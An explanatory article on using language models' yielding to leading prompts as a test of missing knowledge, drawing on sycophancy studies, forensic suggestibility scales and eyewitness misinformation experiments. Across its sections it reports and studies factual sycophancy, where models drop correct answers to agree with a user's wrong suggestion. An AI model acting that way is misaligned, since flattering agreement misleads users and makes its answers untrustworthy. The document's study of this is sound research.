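# Yielding to leading prompts as a test of what language models do not know

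## Why yielding to a suggestion might reveal missing knowledge

A leading prompt suggests a particular answer or takes an unproven claim for granted. Language models often yield to such prompts, meaning that they give the suggested answer or accept the claim when they would not have done so under a neutral prompt. Forensic psychologists score the same behaviour in human witnesses, and researchers who study language models have begun to ask what it reveals about a model's knowledge. The idea is that a model yields most easily on questions whose answers it does not know, so a wrong suggestion would expose the gap.

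This kind of test would be useful because a model's ordinary answers reveal little about what it does not know. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncertain models tend to produce plausible falsehoods rather than state that they cannot answer.

Suppose a user asks a model which planet is the largest in the solar system, and it answers Jupiter. The user repeats the question and adds "I think it's Saturn", but the model still answers Jupiter. Next the user asks for the birth year of Kang Ji-hwan, about whom the model learned almost nothing in training. The model answers 1980. The user repeats the question and adds "I think it's 1990", and the model changes its answer to 1990.

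*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses the name "suggestibility" for a model's tendency to take a suggestion as true. In the paper's example, a model with no information about Kang may put 60% confidence in a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% in 1990, though at most one can be right. The paper's explanation is that when a model has little stored information, it gives a claim more credence just because the claim appears in the prompt. On trivia questions, the model was more suggestible where its own answers were wrong.

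In this test, saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it can reliably give the right answer to a neutral question.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. One token is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, so a researcher with access to the probabilities can read off those for A, B, C and D. If the question is open-ended or only the model's text is available, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

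Developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and acquires most of its factual knowledge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained (a "base model"). It continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. The next stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on example requests and responses so that it answers the question and stops.

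Developers then train the language model on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, and further training raises the probability of the answers people prefer, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is the usual explanation for sycophancy, where a model accommodates the user's beliefs or preferences too much.

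Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use "factual sycophancy" to mean endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, so the term applies only when the model has the relevant knowledge. A model can also agree with a claim because it doesn't know whether the claim is true. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used only facts that a model judged correctly in its examples of sycophancy. A test for missing knowledge looks for the cases that this filter excludes.

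### Putting numbers on uncertainty

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as the birth year of an obscure person, and more knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the matter itself, as with the next toss of a fair coin, and further training does not remove it.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

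H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. With two options at 50% each, H is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. At 90% and 10% it falls to about 0.47 bits, and at 100% and 0% to zero. Entropy does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty: the coin toss and a two-option question on an unknown fact both come out at 1 bit. Tests of knowledge get round this by using questions with one definite answer, so that most of the remaining spread should be epistemic.

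A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated model may still be unable to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If it reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors.

AUROC measures that second ability. It is the chance that a score ranks a random unknown question above a random known one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If the score is simply whether the model yielded, and ties count as half, the formula is short:

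AUROC = 0.5 + (yield rate on unknown questions − yield rate on known questions) / 2

The score therefore depends on how much more often a model yields on questions it can't answer than on those it can. A model that yields on 90% of unknown questions and 85% of known ones scores 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. A model that yields on 40% and 5% scores 0.68, even though it resists most suggestions on both kinds of question.

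In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model 50 or 100 times and computed the entropy of its answers. They then had the model choose among four options, offered it a wrong fifth option and counted how often it switched. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when its sampled answers had all agreed and 77.2% of the time when they had not. With those rates, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.85. For GPT-5.4 on medical diagnosis, the rates were 16.6% and 18.1% respectively, which gives 0.51. These AUROCs measure how well switching separates certain from uncertain questions. This is close to separating known from unknown, but not the same, since a model can be certain and wrong.

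### Why weakly held answers should give way first

The best reason to expect yielding to reveal missing knowledge is that a suggestion must pass a threshold to change the model's answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) define the gap as the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer under a neutral prompt. They define the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

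Suppose a model gives 90% to the right option and 2% to the wrong option that the user is about to suggest. The gap between their log probabilities is ln(0.90/0.02), or about 3.8. On an obscure question, the probabilities might be 30% and 25%, a gap of about 0.2. A suggestion that shifts the gap by 2 toward the wrong option would change the model's answer to the obscure question but not to the first, where the right option would still be about six times as probable as the wrong one.

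This works only if the push is roughly similar from question to question, and Yao and colleagues found that it was. For each of 13 model versions, they sorted the questions it had answered correctly into fifths by gap, then added "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option. The push varied by at most a factor of two or three between the fifths with the smallest and largest gaps, while the gap itself grew several-fold. Yielding was common in the fifth with the smallest gaps and fell steeply as the gap grew.

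Strictly speaking, yielding shows only that the model rated its original answer slightly above the suggested one. Inferring missing knowledge from that small gap is plausible, because a model with no information about someone's birth year has no basis for rating one year far above another. But small gaps and missing knowledge are only loosely linked, and most of the test's problems come from this inference.

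### Comparing questions and comparing models

The test works only if a given model is less likely to know the answer to a question when it yields to a suggestion than when it does not. This does not imply that a model that yields more often than other models knows less than they do.

In a hypothetical example, model A knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions. It yields on 10% of the questions it knows and 40% of those it does not, for a total of 25 yields. Model B knows 90 of the 100 and yields on 30% of the known questions and 70% of the unknown ones, for a total of 34. Model B yields more often even though it knows more, but both models yield at a higher rate on questions they do not know. A single yield can still be weak evidence of missing knowledge. Of A's 25 yields, 20 are on unknown questions, compared with only 7 of B's 34. A yield from B raises the probability that the question is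 unknown from 10% to about 21%, so B still probably knows the answer.

The evidence that models yield more on questions they know less about is fairly consistent. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yielded more often when their original answer was wrong, although in many cases they abandoned a correct one. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) graded the difficulty of questions by how many of three reference models could answer them. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the models they tested gave up 43% of their correct answers on the hardest geography questions and 11% on the easiest.

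The claim about models has some support too. Across the 14 models that Seo and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at −0.73 with the rate of giving up correct answers, so the models that knew more tended to yield less. The correlation is too strong to dismiss, but it is a tendency among those models, and there are good reasons not to infer how much a model knows from how often it yields.

A model can become firmer in its answers, and so yield less, without knowing much more. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining multiplied a model's typical lead, the margin by which it prefers one answer to another, by between two and twenty. Accuracy on three of their four question sets moved by only a few points. The later versions yielded less to a suggestion in the prompt without knowing much more. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans,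 2026) reports a similar result for 56 models. Instruction-tuned versions gave way 16.3% of the time, compared with 23.3% for base versions on the same questions. The tuned versions favoured the truth more strongly before any suggestion, but they were not detectably harder to push relative to the spread of each model's own leads.

Models also differ in how readily they revise any answer. Shapira and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%, and on half of the questions in that comparison the suggestion was right and the model had been wrong. Sonnet's higher rate reflects openness to what the prompt contains, whether right or wrong. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the model with more consistent answers even switched more often. Gemma 3 27B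 gave the same answer every time on about 90% of questions, and Olmo 3.1 32B did so on far fewer, yet on medical diagnosis Gemma switched 41.0% of the time and Olmo 13.1%.

Comparing broad groups of questions within one model can mislead in the same way. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models in six languages and counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Models tended to yield more in the languages where they were more accurate.

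### Three ways the inference can fail

*The model knows and yields.* *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were swapped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still abandoned the correct answer on 32.8% of these in response to at least one wrong opinion from the user. Guo and colleagues found that models also switched on questions where every sampled answer had agreed, at an average rate across seven models of 10.1% in economics and 29.0% in medical diagnosis. Part of this is probably learned deference, a trained readiness to side with the user or another source whether or not the model knows the answer. It raises the yield rate on known questions and so reduces the difference between known and unknown questions that AUROC depends on.

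However, a model that drops a correct answer did not necessarily know it, since it may have picked the right option by luck. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found that a wrong answer attributed to an expert displaced 41.1% of initially correct answers. They describe this figure as a measure of instability, "not proof that the model knew the answer". To show that a model yielded despite knowing the answer, a researcher needs stronger evidence of knowledge than one correct reply.

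A model that does not know an answer may still not yield, because models hold some false beliefs firmly. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers from a small model to each of 5,000 trivia questions and found 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. On 840 of these, the answers were scattered, with no single wrong answer making up more than about a fifth. On 31, the same wrong answer made up more than about 80%. The experiment did not use leading prompts, but by the threshold argument a wrong answer with a large lead should resist a rival suggestion just as a right one does. If these proportions are typical, such firm errors are a small minority of what a model does not know, though they are the errors a user would most want to catch.

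A model may keep its answer even when it is clearly unsure. Olmo 3.1 32B changed its answer on only 4.6% of the business questions where its sampled answers had disagreed, slightly less often than on those where they had agreed. Any unsure model may also keep its answer if the suggestion is implausible, because the suggested answer starts out too unlikely for the prompt to change the outcome.

*The prompt gives the model a good reason to change its answer.* Suppose a model gives 80% to A on a question with two options, and a source known to be right 95% of the time answers B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83%. The model should switch, even if A was correct and it had decent grounds for A. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the probability of B rises to 27%, and the model should stay with A. Shapira and colleagues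 argue that an answer should be judged by the support available when the model gives it, whether or not it turns out to be correct. They found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. A leading prompt that cites an expert or a search result therefore measures, in part, how much the model relies on such sources.

This difficulty never goes away completely, because the test relies on the same reasoning. Wang and Stengel-Eskin remark that a model's suggestibility about Kang's birth year "may not be strictly irrational", because users do not usually mention a birth year at random. Even a bare guess is therefore some evidence to a model with no information. The tester needs a suggestion weak enough that it should not move a model that knows the answer, but strong enough to move one that does not.

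## How forensic psychologists score yielding to leading questions

In the early 1980s Gísli Gudjonsson, an Icelandic psychologist and former detective, devised the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which measures how easily people give way to leading questions and criticism in an interview. Psychologists use it to assess witnesses and suspects whose statements are in dispute. People who remember less tend to score higher, so the scale is a human precedent for using leading prompts to find out what a language model does not know.

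### From the story to the scores

The examiner tells the respondent that the test is about memory and reads a short story aloud. In *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020) used a version of the story with 180 words and 40 scorable details. The respondent repeats everything they remember, scoring one point for each correct detail, and usually does so again about 50 minutes later.

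The examiner then asks 20 questions, five neutral and 15 misleading. Some misleading questions assume a detail that was not in the story. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives the example "Did the boy's bicycle get damaged when it fell to the ground?" Others force a choice between two false options, such as "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?" The Yield 1 score is the number of misleading suggestions the respondent accepts.

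The examiner then says firmly, "You have made a number of errors", asks the respondent to be more accurate and repeats all 20 questions. Every respondent hears this criticism, however well they did. Yield 2 is the number of suggestions the respondent accepts in the second round. Shift is the number of answers that clearly changed between rounds, whatever the new answer is.

Elena, an invented respondent, recalls 14 details of the story. In the first round she accepts six misleading suggestions, including that John grabbed the boy's arm. After the criticism she accepts three she had rejected, withdraws one she had accepted, and changes "arm" to "shoulder". She also changes her answer to one neutral question.

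| Score | What the examiner counts | Maximum | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall | Details recalled straight after the story | 40 | 14 |
| Yield 1 | Suggestions accepted before the criticism | 15 | 6 |
| Yield 2 | Suggestions accepted after the criticism | 15 | 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 |
| Shift | Answers changed after the criticism | 20 | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| Total suggestibility | Yield 1 plus Shift | 35 | 12 |

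Elena got one of her Shift points for withdrawing a false detail, which made her testimony more accurate. A high Shift score therefore shows that someone's answers are unstable, but not that the criticism made them less accurate.

The misleading questions suggest details that the story does not mention, such as damage to the bicycle. An attentive listener can know only that such a detail is new, whereas a question about someone's birth year has one correct answer. On this scale, missing knowledge means being unable to tell that a suggested detail was absent from the story.

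### Three conditions for yielding

Gudjonsson and Clark set out the theory behind the scale in 1986. According to the summary in *Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited* (Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues, 2024), people yield when they are uncertain of the right answer, trust the interviewer's intentions, and expect that they should be able to answer. Elena may have no idea whether the bicycle was damaged and still not yield. She can say no because she suspects a trick, or say she doesn't know because she thinks that is acceptable.

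If all three conditions are necessary, anyone who yields must have been uncertain. Refusing is weaker evidence of certainty, because an uncertain person may refuse out of distrust. A test based on this theory would miss some of what a person does not know, but it would rarely classify something they know as unknown.

Polczyk and colleagues tested whether people yield only when they are uncertain. They gave the scale to 195, 199 and 180 adults in three experiments, using the standard questions for some and a milder set for others. Afterwards they revealed that the test was about suggestibility and went through the questions again. For each question, respondents said that the information had been in the story, that it had not, or that they did not know.

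Respondents had accepted the suggestion in 78% to 86% of cases, depending on the experiment, when they wrongly placed the detail in the story. They had accepted it in 29% to 36% of cases when they did not know whether the detail was there, and in 10% to 21% when they correctly said it was absent. Gudjonsson had written in 2003 that people yield only if they fail to notice the discrepancy between the question and what they heard. Polczyk and colleagues conclude that this is wrong, and their results are hard to reconcile with Gudjonsson's claim.

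If these averages are treated as yield rates, the AUROC formula gives about 0.58 to 0.60 for distinguishing details that respondents were unsure about from those they knew were absent, which is a weak signal. The formula gives roughly 0.8 for details they wrongly placed in the story, but that figure is probably too high. Respondents classified the details after hearing each one twice in the questions, so someone who had agreed that the bicycle was damaged might by then have "remembered" the damage from the story. The rate of yielding on details known to be absent may also be too high because, as the researchers acknowledge, some respondents may have classified a detail correctly by guessing.

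Polczyk and colleagues suspect that people accept details they know were not in the story because they distrust their own memory. Respondents have no reason to think that the examiner planted false details, so they may conclude that they misheard or forgot. The evidence for this is mixed. An earlier study by two of the same researchers found no link between memory distrust and suggestibility, but Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between Yield 1 and scores on a memory distrust questionnaire (*How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to …*).

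If the explanation is right, "uncertainty" in the theory covers both people who have no memory of the point and people who remember it correctly but doubt their memory. Either group may yield, even though the second has the knowledge.

### How much of the score is memory

People who remember less of the story tend to yield more. Among 145 adults who took the standard version without any attempt to make them more resistant, Polczyk and colleagues found that immediate recall correlated at −0.42 with Yield and −0.24 with Shift. Recall can therefore account for about 18% of the variation between people in Yield and 6% in Shift, which are the squares of the correlations. Biondi and colleagues tested 172 people aged 55 and over, in three age groups, and found correlations between recall of the story and Yield from −0.41 to −0.58.

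The link is less dependable in children. *Interrogative suggestibility in children and its relationship with memory and vocabulary* reports that, among 160 children aged 6, 8, 10 and 12, poorer memory went with higher Yield only at ages 10 and 12. But each age group had only 40 children, so a correlation weaker than about 0.3 would have gone undetected.

Much of the variation in scores remains after accounting for memory. In the 2026 study of 229 adults by Gudjonsson and colleagues, age, sex, recall and confabulation (false details that people add to the story unprompted) together explained 10.1% of the variation in Yield 1 and 3.6% in Shift. Adding scores from questionnaires on compliance and memory distrust explained a further 12.6 and 5.7 percentage points, respectively, which left more than three-quarters of the variation in Yield 1 unexplained. The researchers had excluded people with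 unusually poor recall, which probably made memory look less important than it is.

Biondi and colleagues found a much larger role for mental ability. Tests of memory and intelligence explained 42% of the variation in Yield beyond what age and sex explained, and measures of self-esteem, worry and the wish to look good added only 4%. For Shift, the emotional measures explained 23% and the cognitive tests a further 14%. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers entered the cognitive tests first for Yield and the emotional measures first for Shift, and any variation that both groups explain is credited to the group entered first.

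All these correlations compare one person with another, so they do not show that a given person yields on the particular details they have forgotten. Polczyk and colleagues collected answers about individual details, which are closer to a test of this, and their results suggest a weaker link between forgetting a detail and yielding on it. Respondents with better overall recall yielded less even on details they knew to be absent, with a correlation of −0.29. A poor memory may therefore make people readier to yield in general, including on points they have right.

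### Going along without believing

Elena scores a point for agreeing that the bicycle was damaged, whether she believes it or only wants to please the examiner and get the interview over. Forensic psychologists call the first suggestibility and the second compliance. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by whether the person privately accepts the suggestion. A suggestible person does, while a compliant person may go along without believing it. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021) describes compliance as going along with a leading question despite knowing the correct answer. A test for missing knowledge has to exclude such cases.

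Gudjonsson measures compliance with a separate questionnaire, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale. Respondents mark 20 statements about themselves, such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured", as true or false. According to *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Gudjonsson compliance scale*, ten of the original items concern difficulty with pressure and conflict, and five concern eagerness to please. Respondents don't have to remember a story, and nobody tries to mislead them.

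Studies disagree on how compliance relates to Shift and Yield 1. In the original validation study of 119 adults, compliance correlated more strongly with Shift (0.53) than with Yield 1 (0.40), as one would expect if compliant people give way mainly under criticism. Later samples do not repeat this pattern. The correlations with Shift and Yield 1 were 0.17 and 0.25 among the 229 adults in the 2026 study, and 0.17 and 0.50 among 454 children aged 10 to 15. Polczyk and colleagues found almost no correlation with either score. Because of this inconsistency, an examiner cannot use the questionnaire to subtract the compliant answers from someone's Yield score.

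Asking for the story again after a week gives a better indication of belief. The examiner counts the false details from the questions that appear in the retelling, a measure called delayed suggestibility. In the 2026 study, delayed suggestibility had almost no correlation with compliance (−0.03), as one would expect if people repeat false details a week later because they believe them.

However, the measure misses a lot. The 454 children accepted an average of 7.5 of the 15 suggestions, but included an average of only 0.7 when they retold the story. By then they could recall only about a quarter of the story's real details, so a child who left out a false detail may still have believed it.

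### Objections to the scale

Forceful wording raises the score, but people also yield without it. The standard questions may be too forceful, since courts in most countries would not let a lawyer put them to their own witness, and a choice between two false options is particularly hard to resist. Polczyk and colleagues therefore compared the standard questions with a milder set that left out the forced choices. In their first experiment, people who received no warning accepted an average of 5.1 suggestions in the standard version and 3.3 in the milder one.

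The same experiment tested a warning that some questions might be misleading. In the standard version, the warning reduced the average Yield score from 5.1 to 3.2. When respondents knew that the suggested detail was absent from the story, the warning cut their acceptance of it from 21% to 9%. It made no significant difference when they did not know or wrongly believed the detail was in the story. This is encouraging for anyone trying to detect missing knowledge, because the warning mostly removed yields that missing knowledge did not cause.

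*"Don't know" counts as resistance.* A respondent who says they don't know whether the bicycle was damaged scores zero on that question, the same as one who clearly remembers that the story didn't say. The Yield score therefore reflects ignorance only when people fail to admit it. Gudjonsson's research group has responded by counting each kind of resistant answer separately. Of the 15 misleading questions, the 454 children on average answered "no" to 4.7, explained that the detail was not in the story on 1.9, and said "don't know" to only 0.9.

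Gudjonsson and colleagues regard "don't know" as the least secure kind of refusal and associate it with more yielding and shifting after criticism. Under the 1986 theory, an examiner who invites people to say "don't know" weakens their expectation that they should have an answer. Yield scores would then probably fall even if nobody's memory had improved.

*The total score combines Yield and Shift.* Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, analysed the answers of 560 students and found that Yield and Shift formed separate factors, as Gudjonsson's theory predicts. Polczyk and colleagues argue that adding them together makes little sense outside a general clinical assessment. Someone who accepted 12 suggestions and then changed none of their answers would have the same total as Elena, 12.

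People can fake suggestibility. In a 2013 experiment with 80 undergraduates, those told to act suggestible accepted more suggestions than those who responded honestly, but this difference disappeared when the fakers had to do a second task at the same time. Gudjonsson and colleagues trust the suggestibility scale more than the compliance questionnaire because the scale records how people behave in an interview, while the questionnaire relies on self-report.

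Courts have disagreed about the scale's value. Gudjonsson, in *Psychology Reading Room 1*, recounts the case of Engin Raghip, one of three men convicted of murdering an English police officer. In 1988 the Court of Appeal refused to hear Gudjonsson's evidence. In 1991, after three clinical psychologists had testified, all three men won their appeals, and English courts began to accept evidence on suggestibility and compliance more widely. In the United States, the Massachusetts Appeals Court found in 2001 that it had no evidence that the scale was scientifically valid. Two years later, the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled that testimony based on the scale was admissible.

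Otgaar and colleagues wrote their review partly because expert witnesses disagree over whether to test a suspect's suggestibility at all. They conclude that highly suggestible people are more likely to confess falsely, and that compliance is less strongly linked to false confessions. Much of the evidence comes from prisoners who say they once confessed falsely, and researchers can seldom verify those claims. Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns how vulnerable a person is under questioning, not whether they remember a particular fact.

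Critics also object to using the scale on people with intellectual disabilities, whose high scores partly reflect poor memory for a story that means little to them. These people yield less when the questions are about events that mattered to them. A court that wants to measure a lasting trait should see this dependence on memory as a flaw, but a test for missing knowledge relies on it.

### What carries over to a language model

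The two-round design suits language models well, since a tester can suggest an answer to a model, criticise its reply and score the two effects separately. The human results give a good reason to keep the scores separate, because criticism changed answers people were unsure about more often than it changed false beliefs. In the experiments by Polczyk and colleagues, respondents changed 41% to 45% of their answers after criticism when they did not know whether the detail had been in the story, compared with 20% to 23% when they wrongly believed that it had been and 22% to 26% when they knew that it had not.

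The test can even be better controlled with a language model than with a person. An examiner cannot ask Elena a neutral question about the bicycle and later a leading one without the first affecting the second. Her Yield score may therefore include false details that she would have reported without a leading question. Her Shift score has a similar problem, since she hears 15 misleading suggestions before the examiner criticizes her answers. A tester can give a language model the neutral question, the suggestion and the criticism in three separate conversations, so that none affects the others.

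The scoring is harder to apply to language models, because psychologists use the scale to rank people. Elena's Yield score of 6 is meaningful only in comparison with other people's scores, such as the average of 5.1 among the unwarned adults. The score combines her answers to 15 questions, and nobody has validated the scale as a way to tell from a single answer what she remembers about the bicycle. A test of a model's knowledge has to use individual answers in this way, to compare questions within one model.

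The examiner read the story aloud, so they know every detail that Elena heard and that the damaged bicycle was not among them. A tester of language models has no such record of what a model learned in training. The tester could put a story into the prompt, but that would measure how well the model uses the prompt, not its knowledge from training. Even if the tester finds a fact in the training data, the model may not have retained it, so the tester needs separate evidence of what the model knows before deciding whether a yield reveals a gap in that knowledge.

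## What misinformation experiments show about yielding and missing memories

The Gudjonsson scales compare people with one another. To learn whether someone yields because a particular memory is missing, psychologists can show a group of people the same event, mislead some of them about one detail, and compare their answers with the others'. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began such experiments in the 1970s. Misled witnesses usually report the detail less accurately, which is called the misinformation effect. Psychologists still disagree about how often these witnesses have lost the memory, never had it, or still have it but give the suggested answer.

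### How a question changes a witness's report

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 mph on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed made almost no difference. The average estimate was 37.7 mph for a staged crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two at 40 mph. The students had little idea of the speed, so they had little basis for resisting the verb's suggestion. Loftus and Palmer pointed out that the verb need not have changed anyone's memory, since a student undecided between 30 and 40 mph might have picked the higher number after reading "smashed".

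In Loftus and Palmer's second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a car crash and returned a week later to say whether they had seen broken glass, which the film did not show. Of the 50 students whose question about the cars' speed had used the verb "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question had used "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer suggest that the verb had become part of the memory. But a student who remembered nothing about glass could also have inferred it from the idea of a violent crash.

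In the best-known experiment, the witnesses had seen the detail they were later asked about. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw a slide of the car at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. In a questionnaire, the researchers then asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign", or at the yield sign. For 100 students the question mentioned the wrong sign, which was a planted premise, a false claim that the question presupposes. Twenty minutes later the students had to choose which of the two slides they had seen. They chose correctly 75% of the time if the question had mentioned the right sign and 41% if it had mentioned the wrong one.

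Some students might have remembered the right sign and chosen the other to please the experimenter. To check, Loftus and colleagues repeated the experiment, then revealed its purpose and asked which sign the students had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two (12%) named the right sign and said the questionnaire had mentioned the other. This is weak evidence against compliance, because the group was tiny and students had to recall the wording of a minor question to count as having noticed the conflict. Even among misled students who had chosen the right slide, only 31% got both answers right.

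In a recent replication, *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) used a crash filmed in a video game. Participants bet points on their choice between four answers, which gave them a reason to report what they actually remembered. The effect became smaller but did not disappear, so a wish to please probably explains some of it.

### How missing memories can produce the effect

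Loftus and her colleagues thought that the false detail had altered or suppressed the true one in memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall that this bothered other psychologists, because the textbooks of the time held that memories are permanent once stored. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the experiments did not show this. Many witnesses never store the true detail. If they later read about a stop sign, they have no reason to doubt it, so they choose the stop sign on the test. The misled group then scores worse than the control group even though nobody in it has lost a memory.

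There is good evidence that many of the students had not stored the sign. When Loftus and colleagues asked 90 people to fill in a diagram of the accident right after the slides, 45% drew or named the correct sign. When the diagram already showed the car at the intersection to direct their attention there, just over half did.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides showed a maintenance man stealing from an office where he had come to repair a chair. Suppose he holds a hammer, and one group later reads an account of the theft that calls it a screwdriver, while the control group's account calls it a "tool". Suppose also that 40 of every 100 people in each group remember the hammer and the other 60 never stored it.

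In the control group, the 40 who remember the hammer choose correctly and the other 60 guess, so 70 are right. In the misled group, suppose that 30 of the 60 who don't remember the hammer remember the screwdriver from the account and choose it, and that 10 of the 40 who do remember the hammer trust the account more than their own memory.

| Misled group | People | Correct if the choice is hammer or screwdriver | Correct if the choice is hammer or wrench |
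|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the hammer and rely on that memory | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Remember the hammer but trust the account | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Remember only the screwdriver from the account | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Remember neither tool | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 70 |

When the screwdriver is an option on the test, accuracy is 25 points lower in the misled group than in the control group, even though no memory has been damaged. People without the memory account for 15 of those points, and people who have it account for 10. This split cannot be worked out from the size of the effect alone.

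The last column shows McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, which replaces the suggested answer with a new one, here a wrench, and offers it beside the true detail. In both the misled and control groups, people who remember the hammer can choose it, and the rest guess. If the account had erased the hammer from some people's memory, the misled group would do worse than the control group on this test too. In six experiments, the misled groups averaged about 72% correct and the control groups about 75%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When McCloskey and Zaragoza included the suggested answer as a choice, they found the usual large effect.

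### Whether suggestions also damage memory

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in *The Fate of Memory* that the modified test might not be sensitive enough to detect real memory damage. Guessing conceals half of any loss. If the account erased the memory of the hammer for 10 people in 100, five of them would still choose it by luck, and accuracy would fall by only five points.

Pooling many experiments helps with this problem. In *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) collected 44 comparisons that used the modified test. Only 14 were significant on their own, but overall the misled groups were right 71.7% of the time and the control groups 75.8%. If people without the memory guess correctly half the time, about 52% of people in the control groups and 43% in the misled groups could use the original memory.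 Misinformation therefore seems to make some memories unusable, but not nearly enough to explain a fall from 75% to 41%.

In his 1989 experiments, Belli used yes-or-no questions to try to separate this interference from acceptance. He asked some witnesses whether they had seen the original item and others whether they had seen a new one. In the office theft example, someone who never stored a memory of the tool and accepts the screwdriver will say no to the hammer, which is wrong, and no to the wrench, which is right. Acceptance by people without the memory should therefore reduce correct answers about the hammer by as much as it increases them about the wrench. Belli found that the loss was larger than the gain and concluded that interference also played a part.

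Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked 72 students about all three items and found a similar imbalance. Misled students recognised the original 43% of the time, compared with 65% in the control condition, but students in both conditions rejected new items 76% of the time. However, someone who remembers the hammer but trusts the account would produce the same imbalance, because they would say no to the hammer and would have rejected the wrench anyway. The yes-or-no results rule out the explanation that the effect comes only from people who never stored the detail, but they don't show that people who did store it had lost it.

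This part of the dispute matters less for language models. A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so it cannot overwrite what the model learned in training. The tester can recover the original answer by asking again in a new conversation. Like a participant in these experiments, though, a model may give the suggested answer even when it has the right one available.

### Yielding by people who remember

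In Loftus and colleagues' largest experiment, with 648 students, those who took the test straight after the slides and a questionnaire that mentioned no sign were right up to 87% of the time. Allowing for lucky guesses, about 74% of them must have remembered the sign. If only the other 26% had accepted a false suggestion, accuracy in the misled group could not have fallen below 74%. It was well below 50%, so many students who would otherwise have chosen correctly did not. Each of these groups had only 24 students, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. The memory damage found with the modified test is also too small to explain the gap, although those experiments used different materials.

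Students did worse when their memory of the slides was weaker. After two days, those who had read nothing about the sign were choosing at random. When the misleading question came just before the test, accuracy fell as the time since the slides increased. Averaged over delays from 20 minutes to a week, accuracy was 31.5% when the question came just before the test and 46% when it came straight after the slides. Loftus and colleagues attributed this difference to a weaker original memory, but the false sign was also fresher in the students' minds.

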